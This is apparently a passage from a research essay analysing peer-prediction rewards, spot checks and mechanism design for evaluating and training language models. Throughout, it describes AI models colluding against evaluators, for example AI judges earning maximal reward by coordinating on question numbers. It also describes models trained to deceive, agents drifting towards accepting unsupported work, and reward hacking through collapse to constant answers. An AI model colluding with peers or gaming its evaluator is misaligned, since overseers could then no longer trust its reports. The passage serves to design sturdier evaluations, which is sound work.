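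Models can also start to accept one another's errors without planning to collude. In the game *PROVE* (2026) studies, an agent decides whether to accept a peer's work. If the work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it without evidence gives an expected reward of $10p$, and rejecting it gives $10(1-p)$. Accepting therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the peer is right more than half the time. In the environment the paper tests, a penalty for accepting incorrect work would have to exceed about 11 to make rejecting the better choice, and the required penalty grows without limit as the peer becomes more reliable.

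## Training language models on rewards computed from other models' answers

Developers can use a score to rank a model's finished answers without changing the model, or they can use the same score as a reward to train it. A language model is a *policy* that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, developers sample answers from the policy, score them and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

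Training can only reinforce answers that the model has already produced, whereas a bidder in an auction can compare all the bids open to it and choose the best. An honest answer that the model never samples therefore cannot become more common, however well it would score. If two models happen to give matching answers and the reward favours a match, each update makes the next match more likely, so the models can come to collude without a side contract. When several models train together, a guarantee that honesty is best if the others are honest no longer applies if the others become dishonest during training.

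Models can drift in this way even when their parameters don't change. In the game that *PROVE* studies, where agents accept or reject one another's work, the base model solves 86 to 87 per cent of its tasks. An agent that follows the rules by rejecting unsupported work is therefore usually told it was wrong. The agents write private reflections on this feedback, and over time they drift towards accepting work without evidence.

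### Training one model while its peers stay fixed

Qiu and colleagues deliberately lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its accuracy with their peer prediction score, without using any known answers.

They produced the training data by having four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters. They used the scores to build 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. They then applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the high-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

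Peer prediction training recovered most of the lost accuracy, according to Qiu and colleagues, who show the results in a graph without giving the percentages. Training on a judge's ratings recovered less, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger. Peer prediction training had little effect on a Llama model that had not gone through the deceptive training.

Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is robust when a model is optimised against it. But they fixed the pairs before training began, so the model could not try new answers and discover which ones the expert overrated. Its peers and the expert did not learn during training.

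The experiment also doesn't test training against a coalition, because only one of the four participants was deceptive. In the evaluations with Mistral-7B as the expert, deceivers outscored honest participants once half the group was deceptive. Pairs built from those scores would have trained the model to deceive.

The pairs also fit the theory poorly because they can compare answers from different participants, and incentive compatibility doesn't ensure that honest participants outrank deceivers, as the earlier evaluation with three deceivers showed. Developers could avoid this mismatch by sampling several answers from one participant and scoring them all against the same peer answers.

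### When both agents learn

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents that adapt to each other. Alice and Bob label a series of items yes or no and earn a sequential version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for photo labels. Alice gains 1 if her label matches Bob's on the same item and loses 1 if it matches his label on the previous item. Bob is paid the same way. For each item, each agent chooses whether to report what it sees, report the opposite, say yes regardless, or say no regardless.

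Economists often assume that learners have *no regret*, meaning that in the long run they do at least as well on average as the best single option would have done. Feng, Yu and Chen prove that this assumption can't guarantee honesty under any payment rule that uses a fixed number of recent rounds. In their proof, the agents ignore the items and report a sequence of labels they agreed on in advance.

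Under the payment above, the two agents could alternate between yes and no together. Their answers would match on every item and never match across consecutive items, so each agent would earn 1 per item, compared with 0.18 for honest raters in the earlier example with photos of buses. Neither agent could earn more by using one of the four fixed options, because each averages about zero against a partner who alternates.

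The outcome is better if agents choose among the four options based only on what each would have earned so far. Feng, Yu and Chen consider learning rules that favour options with higher totals and almost always choose an option once it is far enough ahead. One such rule makes each option's probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is its total and $\beta$ is a positive constant. They prove that if two such learners have positively correlated observations, they eventually either both report honestly or both report the opposite of what they observe.

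Constant answers lose to other strategies because their totals cannot grow. If Alice always says yes, she gains 1 when Bob switches from no to yes and loses 1 when he switches back, so her total stays between −1 and 1. If Bob is honest, Alice would earn about 180 over 1,000 photos by being honest and lose about 180 by reporting the opposite. If one agent is honest while the other reports the opposite, both lose on average until one of them switches strategy.

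The 2022 conference version claimed this result under weaker conditions. After Sergey Alexeev found a problem, the revised version added a condition that the chance of choosing another option must shrink fast enough as the leading option pulls ahead. Without it, the probability of choosing the shared option still approaches 1, but the agents may never stop occasionally choosing other options. The revised version also notes that the paper's simulations don't verify the theorem, because the simulated observations weren't positively correlated in the way it requires.

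The theorem covers two agents, two possible labels and four options. A language model has many more options because its answer can depend on anything in the prompt, including a question number, as in the file-number rule for photos. The theorem also assumes that each agent learns what all four options would have earned, whereas reinforcement learning usually scores only the answers the model samples.

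### Judges that reward one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies a payment of this kind to several judges, which decide whether another model's answers are correct. It divides a batch of answers into two sets. For each set and each pair of judges $i$ and $j$, it makes a two-by-two table that counts how often both accepted an answer, both rejected it, or only one of them accepted it. If $M_1^{ij}$ and $M_2^{ij}$ are the two tables, judge $i$ earns

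$$\sum_{j\ne i}\det(M_1^{ij})\det(M_2^{ij}).$$

The determinant of a table is the number of joint acceptances times the number of joint rejections, minus the product of the two disagreement counts. A judge that accepts everything gets no reward, because every determinant is then zero.

The paper proves that honesty is best for each judge whatever rules the others follow, provided that each judge applies one rule to all the answers and that the judges' errors are independent. A rule based on question numbers doesn't meet the first condition. Suppose each set has four answers, half of all answers are correct, and each judge is right 80 per cent of the time. Two honest judges earn an average of 1.17 each from their pairing. If two judges instead accept odd-numbered answers and reject even-numbered ones, and each set contains two odd-numbered and two even-numbered answers, they earn 16 each,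 the highest possible reward. A third judge that reports honestly earns nothing on average.

After each batch, the method raises the probability of verdicts that increase a judge's reward, without changing the underlying model's parameters. The paper states that these updates lead to a unique, honest equilibrium. They cannot do so from every starting point, because all judges accepting everything is also an equilibrium. The determinants are then zero, and no judge can change that alone. The paper avoids this problem by keeping the judges close to an honest policy.

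The experiments trained three judges of about 7 billion parameters each, with ten updates on batches of eight questions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the judges' majority verdict and of the best earlier method. ARC tests school science, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Test | Best earlier method | Peer rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.61 | 91.78 |
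| ARC-Challenge | 78.03 | 87.01 |
| MMLU | 59.98 | 70.73 |
| GPQA | 18.08 | 22.54 |

Much of the improvement came from weaker judges catching up with the strongest. On ARC-Challenge, the three judges started at 82.9, 57.2 and 59.8 per cent and finished between 85 and 86.2. A good judge can therefore improve its peers, but the judges were different models and none was told to deceive, so the experiments don't show how a dishonest majority would affect an honest judge.

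The judges were also not fully independent. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also the model whose answers the judges assessed, and another was a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. Shared errors can remain after the updates. In one example, all three judges initially accepted the wrong answer that a mouse running from a coyote shows learned behaviour, and two still accepted it afterwards.

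### Training on a combined answer

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, train the models' parameters using an answer that the group produces together. Several models answer a mathematics problem in turn, and each sees the answers that came before its own. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as the combined answer. For each earlier model $i$, the method measures how much its answer $y_i$ to problem $x$ helps predict the combined one:

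$$r_i=\log p_i(y_N\mid x,y_i)-\log p_i(y_N\mid x).$$

This resembles Qiu and colleagues' score, except that the probabilities $p_i$ come from the model that wrote the answer instead of a separate expert. The method then trains the model on its own answer, with the weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{r_i/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is 3 in the experiments. The last model trains on the combined answer, and the order changes with each pass through the data.

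This weight most strongly reinforces answers that fit the combined answer poorly, although the paper describes it as a way to correct them. Training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, and an answer that makes the combined one 20 times less likely gets a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for one that makes it 20 times more likely. The score therefore doesn't reward predicting the group's answer, and the gains may come from another part of the method, such as the training on combined answers.

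The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. After five passes, accuracy rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points on SimulEq (simultaneous equations), 2.2 on MATH-500-Numeric (harder problems with whole-number answers) and 4.3 on MultiArith (arithmetic word problems). On SimulEq, Qwen improved from 21.4 to 25.5 per cent, while fine-tuning it on majority-vote answers lowered its accuracy to 20.2 per cent. The models trained on the test questions, though without the correct answers, so these results don't show whether they would do better on new questions.

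Feng, Zhang and colleagues did not instruct any participant to be dishonest. The closest they came to testing identical participants was pairing the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA 3.2, both of which improved. Models from the same family may share mistakes, but these two differed in ability, so the test does not show what identical copies would do.

Their theoretical analysis cannot predict a collapse either. It describes each model's ability $s_i$ and the quality $v$ of the group's evaluation, both between 0 and 1, by

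$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=\alpha(1-s_i)\max(v-s_i,0),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\beta(1-v)\max_i s_i,$$

with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Neither quantity can ever fall. As long as one model starts with some ability, the equations even imply that every model approaches perfect accuracy. In the experiments, improvement slowed within five passes, and the best model reached only 25.5 per cent on SimulEq and 33.8 per cent on MATH-500-Numeric.

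### Collapse to the same answer

Rewarding agreement alone can make a model worse. Developers often sample several answers from one model and reward those that match the majority. The samples serve as one another's peers, but they all come from the same policy, so each update changes all of them at once.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. If the developer samples five answers and gives a reward of 1 to each answer in the majority, a wrong answer receives 0.82 on average and a correct one 0.52. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common. Once its share reaches 90 per cent, a wrong answer receives 0.996 on average and a correct one only 0.05, so the incentive to agree on the error is stronger. If the correct answer had started at 60 per cent, the same process would have made it more common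 instead.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues more generally that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This helps explain why such training can work at first, on questions the model usually gets right.

With longer training, the model may find an answer that earns the full reward on every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. The model had begun to produce almost random text, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

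*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which the reasoning remained sound. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0 again. It received the full reward both times because all its sampled answers were 0.

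This kind of collapse can be hard to notice from performance on other tasks. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained by majority vote on mathematics learned to put a consistent but wrong answer in the box that the scoring program read, but their results on programming and general-knowledge tests barely changed. When the reward depended on how certain the model was, the collapse produced repetitive text and lowered performance on those other tests too.

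Rewarding agreement between separate agents can cause similar problems. In preliminary experiments for *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025), a reward for consensus often made the agents' conclusions less accurate.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several safeguards. One, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the samples, before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey notes that such methods reduce the problem but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

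A reward that corrects for chance agreement, like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, removes the gain from giving the same answer to every question, but it may not help models that have already collapsed to one answer. If every other agent always says yes, an agent that starts answering honestly still gets no reward. In Feng, Yu and Chen's model, agents escape because each continues to report what it sees, or the opposite, at least a quarter of the time, but a language model that has collapsed may no longer sample any other answer.

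Developers can add an exploration bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested how large this bonus must be, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Without enough exploration, the model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. The paper calculated a threshold for the bonus under a majority-vote reward. When the model started with varied answers, every run collapsed at 0.8 times the threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times.

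Reversing a collapse can take a larger bonus than preventing one. In one version of the training, with groups of 16 or 64 sampled answers, a bonus that kept a model's answers varied was too small to restore variety once the model had collapsed to one letter.

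## Which protections can hold when the agents are AI models

Che and Kim's ex post conditions can protect a supplier outside the coalition because the supplier weighs the price against its own cost of doing the job when deciding whether to accept. A language model has no equivalent cost if its reward depends only on how its answers compare with those of other models.

### Ex post honesty makes a comparison reward flat

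Let $r_i(a_i,a_{-i})$ be model $i$'s reward when it reports $a_i$ and the others report $a_{-i}$, and suppose that nothing else matters to it. Take any two answers, $x$ and $y$. Ex post IC requires the first inequality when the model's true answer is $x$ and the second when it is $y$:

$$r_i(x,a_{-i})\ge r_i(y,a_{-i}),\qquad r_i(y,a_{-i})\ge r_i(x,a_{-i}).$$

Both must hold for every combination of the others' reports, so the two rewards are equal and the model earns the same whatever it reports. It has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be honest or to work on the question.

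This result does not apply to suppliers, because their costs affect their payoffs. At a price of 0.5, a supplier with a cost of 0.4 gains 0.1 from the job and one with a cost of 0.7 loses 0.2, so the same auction can give both a reason to bid honestly.

A pure comparison scheme can therefore give outsiders the protection in Theorem 3 only by paying a flat fee, which makes that protection empty. The evaluator can instead make honesty best on average, as peer prediction does, but that guarantee depends on how the other models answer. To make honesty strictly worthwhile whatever they answer, the evaluator must add a stake in the decision or a check against a verified answer.

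Suppose the evaluator gives a long task to whichever model reports needing the least computing time, and subtracts the time used from that model's reward. Computing time then takes the place of a supplier's cost, and the lowest-bid auction works as before. This makes models honest about how much computing time they need, but not about whether a proof is correct. To give a model a stake in the proof being correct, the evaluator could make the model use it in a later task whose result the evaluator can check.

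### How many answers to verify

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant also grades a random share of the essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the teaching assistant on those essays and receive a constant amount for the rest. The reward doesn't depend on other students' grades, so a coalition cannot change what an honest student earns.

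The same rule can apply to models that answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose the evaluator verifies a share $q$ of the answers and pays $R$ for each verified answer that is right. A model believes that its answer is right with probability $a$, which is above 1/2. If it reports the opposite, its expected reward falls by $qR(2a-1)$. If a coalition offers it a bonus of $g$ for the false answer, honesty pays more when

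$$q>\frac{g}{R(2a-1)}.$$

With a bonus of 0.06, the thresholds that $q$ must exceed are these:

| Model's confidence in its answer | Share to verify if $R=1$ | Share to verify if $R=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 6.7 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 30 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 52 per cent | more than all of them | 15 per cent |

A model that is almost guessing loses little by lying, so the evaluator has to verify more of its answers or increase the reward for each one. Larger rewards reduce the number of checks needed but make the reward noisier. At 80 per cent confidence, both options in the table give an honest model an average reward of 0.08 per answer, but the variance is about 11 times as large when $R=10$. In training, that noise makes it harder to tell which answers deserved reinforcement.

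The evaluator can also create the bonus by accident if it pays for unverified answers by comparing them with other agents' answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for labelling photos gives honest raters 0.18 per photo and raters who follow the file-number rule 0.50. If the whole panel colludes, honest labels are right 80 per cent of the time, and a verified photo pays 1 for a correct label, then honesty earns $0.8q+0.18(1-q)$ when a share $q$ of the photos is verified. The file-number rule still earns 0.50, so the evaluator must verify about 52 per cent of the photos to make honesty pay as well. If unverified photos pay a constant amount instead, verifying any positive share makes honesty pay more than the rule, provided that looking at the photos takes no effort.

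Gao and colleagues prove that, under a condition met by every applicable peer-prediction rule they knew of, constant pay with spot checks makes honest effort the best choice whatever the others do. This also takes fewer checks than making honesty the best-paid equilibrium under a rule that combines peer prediction with spot checks. They also prove that reports alone can't guarantee such an equilibrium if the rule must work without information about how the reports are distributed. Students can coordinate on something easy to see, such as an essay's length, and their reports alone don't show whether they did this or made the judgement the rule is meant to reward.

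*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) qualifies the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It cites experiments in which peer prediction was about as sensitive to a rater's effort as random checks on 20 per cent of tasks. But the paper's own model assumes that raters choose only how hard to work and then report what they see, so it measures how well a score rewards effort and doesn't cover raters who coordinate their reports.

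Spot checks also do not deter colluders from all reporting what one of them saw. Each colluder is still right 80 per cent of the time, and their reports always match. They earn exactly what honest raters earn if pay for unverified photos is constant, and more under comparison pay unless the evaluator checks every photo. Three colluders who pool their observations and all report the majority view are right 89.6 per cent of the time, so they gain under constant pay too. Pooling makes the reports more accurate, but the evaluator no longer gets three independent opinions.

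Under spot checks, honesty is therefore the best strategy whatever the others report, as long as the model doesn't learn what they observed. Models must also be unable to tell which answers the evaluator can verify. If they can recognise questions with no known answer, the relevant $q$ is zero for those questions, which are the ones where evaluators most want to use peer comparison.

### Independent types or correlated answers

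Theorem 3 assumes that types are independent, but peer prediction needs them to be correlated. If the other models' answers are unrelated to model $i$'s own, the average reward for reporting $x$ is the same whether its true answer is $x$ or $y$. The two inequalities then apply to average rewards, so the average rewards for reporting $x$ and $y$ must be equal. Independence therefore removes even the weaker incentive that peer prediction offers.

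Models' computing needs are probably correlated, like their answers, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for others. This could complicate an evaluator's plan to use each approach where it fits, with an auction for computing time and peer prediction for answers.

Language models' answers are correlated, but much of the correlation comes from shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

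A new calculation shows how this could weaken the incentive to answer correctly when models are paid for matching. Suppose two wrong models choose independently from the same distribution over three wrong answers, and the two less popular answers are equally common. If the models match 60 per cent of the time, the most popular wrong answer attracts about 75 per cent of wrong models. A model that has found the right answer then has a higher expected payment from giving the popular wrong one if it estimates its peer's chance of error at above 57 per cent. If wrong answers were evenly spread, that threshold would be 75 per cent.

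Models' forecasting errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The models' figure can overstate how many mistakes they share, since some of the correlation may come from unlikely outcomes that surprise every well-informed forecaster.

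Sun and colleagues use a standard formula to convert such correlations into an effective panel size. If each pair of $n$ members has error correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent members when the evaluator averages their answers. At the mean correlation of 0.77, the three forecasting models are worth about 1.2.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole panel fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and on every question either none or exactly two of them are wrong, with the four possible cases equally likely. The errors of any two models are then uncorrelated, and the three models never all fail together. Suppose instead that either exactly one or all three are wrong, again with four equally likely cases. Every pair is still uncorrelated, but all three fail together on a quarter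 of the questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same question. On 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on 17, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted by a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations. Because the count is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. On free-response science questions, graded by a panel of language models, the joint failure rate was 12.7 per cent.

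When every model is wrong, no vote or comparison among their answers can select a correct one. Without an answer key, an evaluator also can't tell from matching answers whether the models made the same mistake or told the same lie.

### Copies with little to hide from one another

Information rents limit a coalition in Che and Kim's mechanism. These rents exist only if the coalition's members have private information, and copies of one model may have very little.

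*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of the same model, all honest, forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, while one copy alone was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Across the model families tested, the errors of two copies had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

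Suppose two copies in a coalition answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. They agree on 68 per cent of the questions if their errors are independent, and on about 90 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, a copy can usually predict its partner's answer from its own.

Copies can still have private information if the evaluator gives them different documents or tools. But information rents also require members who would mislead each other for their own benefit. If the developer rewards every copy with the group's total score, no copy gains by misleading the organiser, no matter how much their information differs.

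The evaluator then faces a coalition like the two suppliers who could see each other's costs and reduced the outsider's expected profit by three quarters.

### Scores, money and the option of staying out

Individual rationality is meant to keep agents from leaving. If the suppliers in the two-supplier auction had to take part, the buyer could charge each a fixed fee of 1/6, their average profit, without changing their incentives. The buyer would then pay 1/3 on average, which is the average cost of doing the job. An evaluator can likewise test a model without offering it anything. But the evaluator saves no money by giving low scores, because scores are free to award.

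Participation still matters to developers, who decide whether to submit a model and may refuse if a coalition can push the model's rank down. The model may also be able to opt out by declining to answer, if that scores zero. In the yes-or-no example for Qiu and colleagues' score, an honest participant's expected score is 0.222 when its partner is honest. It falls to −0.263 if the partner follows a hidden code while the expert still expects honest answers, so the participant would do better to decline and score zero.

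Unlike people, models also can't make side payments, because one model can't give part of its score to another. This makes it harder to sustain plans that leave some members with nothing. In Jurca and Faltings's plan with three bad reviews and one good one, for example, the customer who writes the good review earns almost nothing. A copy of a model in that position has no reason to continue if each copy is trained on its own score, but training them on the group's total has the same effect as pooling the money.

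Risk may be less of a problem for models than for people. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a higher average reward, so risk neutrality is a reasonable first approximation, and a negative score does not bankrupt a model. According to Xu and colleagues, harsh penalties can make even rare spot checks effective, but most applications with human workers rule out such penalties because pay can't be negative. An evaluator can use them on models, though they make training noisier.

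Software agents that trade with one another may hold money, and the evaluator can then require a deposit. Sun and colleagues consider a panel in which $t$ members must approve a piece of work before the buyer pays. Each member that approves bad work loses a deposit $b$ with probability $q$. Buying enough votes to gain $g$ does not pay if

$$b>\frac{g}{tq}.$$

If the gain is 30, three votes are required and the chance of a penalty is 20 per cent, the deposit must exceed 50. An honest member that mistakenly approves bad work on 5 per cent of its jobs would lose about 0.50 per job on average, and the member will leave unless the buyer covers that loss.

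Deposits deter bribes but don't prevent shared mistakes. If a misleading document costing 5 is certain to fool every copy of the same model, the attack costs 5 however large the deposit is, because the attacker doesn't need to buy any votes. A larger panel may not help either. Sun and colleagues construct panels whose error rate, at any size, is at least the members' own error rate times their correlation $\rho$. If members are wrong 20 per cent of the time and $\rho$ is 0.68, such a panel errs at least 13.6 per cent of the time.

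### What a fixed payment leaves unprotected

Che and Kim's principal receives a constant payoff because its benefit depends only on the decision. The buyer values a completed job equally no matter which supplier does it. But an evaluator's benefit from approving an answer depends on whether the answer is right, and the reports may misstate that.

Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from approving a right answer and loses 5 from approving a wrong one. Paying the panel a fixed amount keeps the evaluator's spending constant, but the evaluator still loses 5 if the panel approves a wrong answer. It could pass that loss on to the panel only if it later learned that the answer was wrong. Che and Kim's protection, which costs their buyer nothing, therefore requires a verified outcome here, just as spot checks do.

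### Whom to suspect

To use Theorem 3, the principal must name two members of the coalition. Identical weights are the clearest sign that two models may act together, since copies tend to respond to the same prompt in the same way. A shared developer or architecture is weaker evidence. On the leaderboard with 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that two wrong models agreed about 40 per cent of the time at baseline, and that a shared developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6 points.

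Accuracy can matter more than either. On the other leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed only 2.2 points more often, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others 5.5 points more often. Two models on that leaderboard, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

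*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise calls organisational and architectural labels weak proxies for independence. It recommends using models' behaviour to estimate how they are related, then checking whether those estimates predict real failures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose such a measure. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their similarity is

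$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models agree 70 per cent of the time and would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, their similarity is 0.4. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also detects small differences in confidence.

AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even across model families. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent). Goel and colleagues found this effect in all nine judges they tested, after controlling for accuracy. Their results also suggest that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

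An evaluator should therefore be careful about treating similarity as proof of collusion. Accurate models resemble one another, so a classifier based on similarity would tend to flag the best honest ones. Wrongly suspecting honest bidders was also the worse mistake in Kudva and colleagues' auction. But a coalition with a secret signal could look ordinary on the test questions used to measure similarity.

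Models can behave like a coalition when nobody has told them to coordinate. Examples include the judges in Goel and colleagues' tests, the agents in *PROVE* that came to accept one another's unsupported work, and the deceivers in Qiu and colleagues' test with four participants. Each result can be explained without an agreement between the models, for example by shared training, a response to the same feedback or, in Qiu and colleagues' test, an instruction to lie. The results are evidence of matching behaviour, which earns a comparison reward whether or not it was planned, but not of a plan to collude.

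### Whether the results can guide evaluation design

The best argument for using these results is that training reinforces lies that score well, whether or not any model intends to collude. Qiu and colleagues argue that incentive compatibility matters both for models trained on a score and for models that reason about how to maximise one. An evaluator can calculate in advance what a coalition would gain from a hidden code or a shared wrong answer, then change the rewards or the number of checks.

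An evaluator can also do things that a buyer can't. It can run the same model many times, keep the copies apart, reword the questions to disrupt any code the models use to collude, and train a coalition of models to test the evaluator's scoring rule by attacking it. It can also limit peer scores to subjects where they track accuracy well. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.66 in scientific and technical subjects and 0.33 in others.

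The best argument against relying on them is that a designer can't set a payment rule to outweigh a motive without knowing the motive's size. Suppose a model has learned to protect another model from a bad evaluation. That goal acts like the bonus $g$ in the spot-check formula, but its value isn't written in any contract. With a confidence of 80 per cent and a reward of 1, checking 10 per cent of the answers outweighs a bonus of 0.05 but not one of 0.07.

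Several assumptions can also fail together. If a panel consists of copies of one model, its members share errors, know most of what the others know and may all train on the same total reward. The evaluator may have no verified answers, and it probably lacks the correct shared beliefs that Che and Kim describe as a demanding assumption. Experiments have not yet shown whether protections hold under these conditions, because the participants in Qiu and colleagues' study followed prompts or had learned to deceive in earlier training, and had no chance to learn a joint strategy for exploiting the score.

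These objections weaken the guarantees much more than they weaken the impossibility results. A proof that no payments can work against a coalition of suppliers or customers still holds when the coalition's members know more about one another. Jurca and Faltings's limit of one half, for instance, holds even for colluders who cannot share their observations or earnings, and copies of a model may be able to share both.
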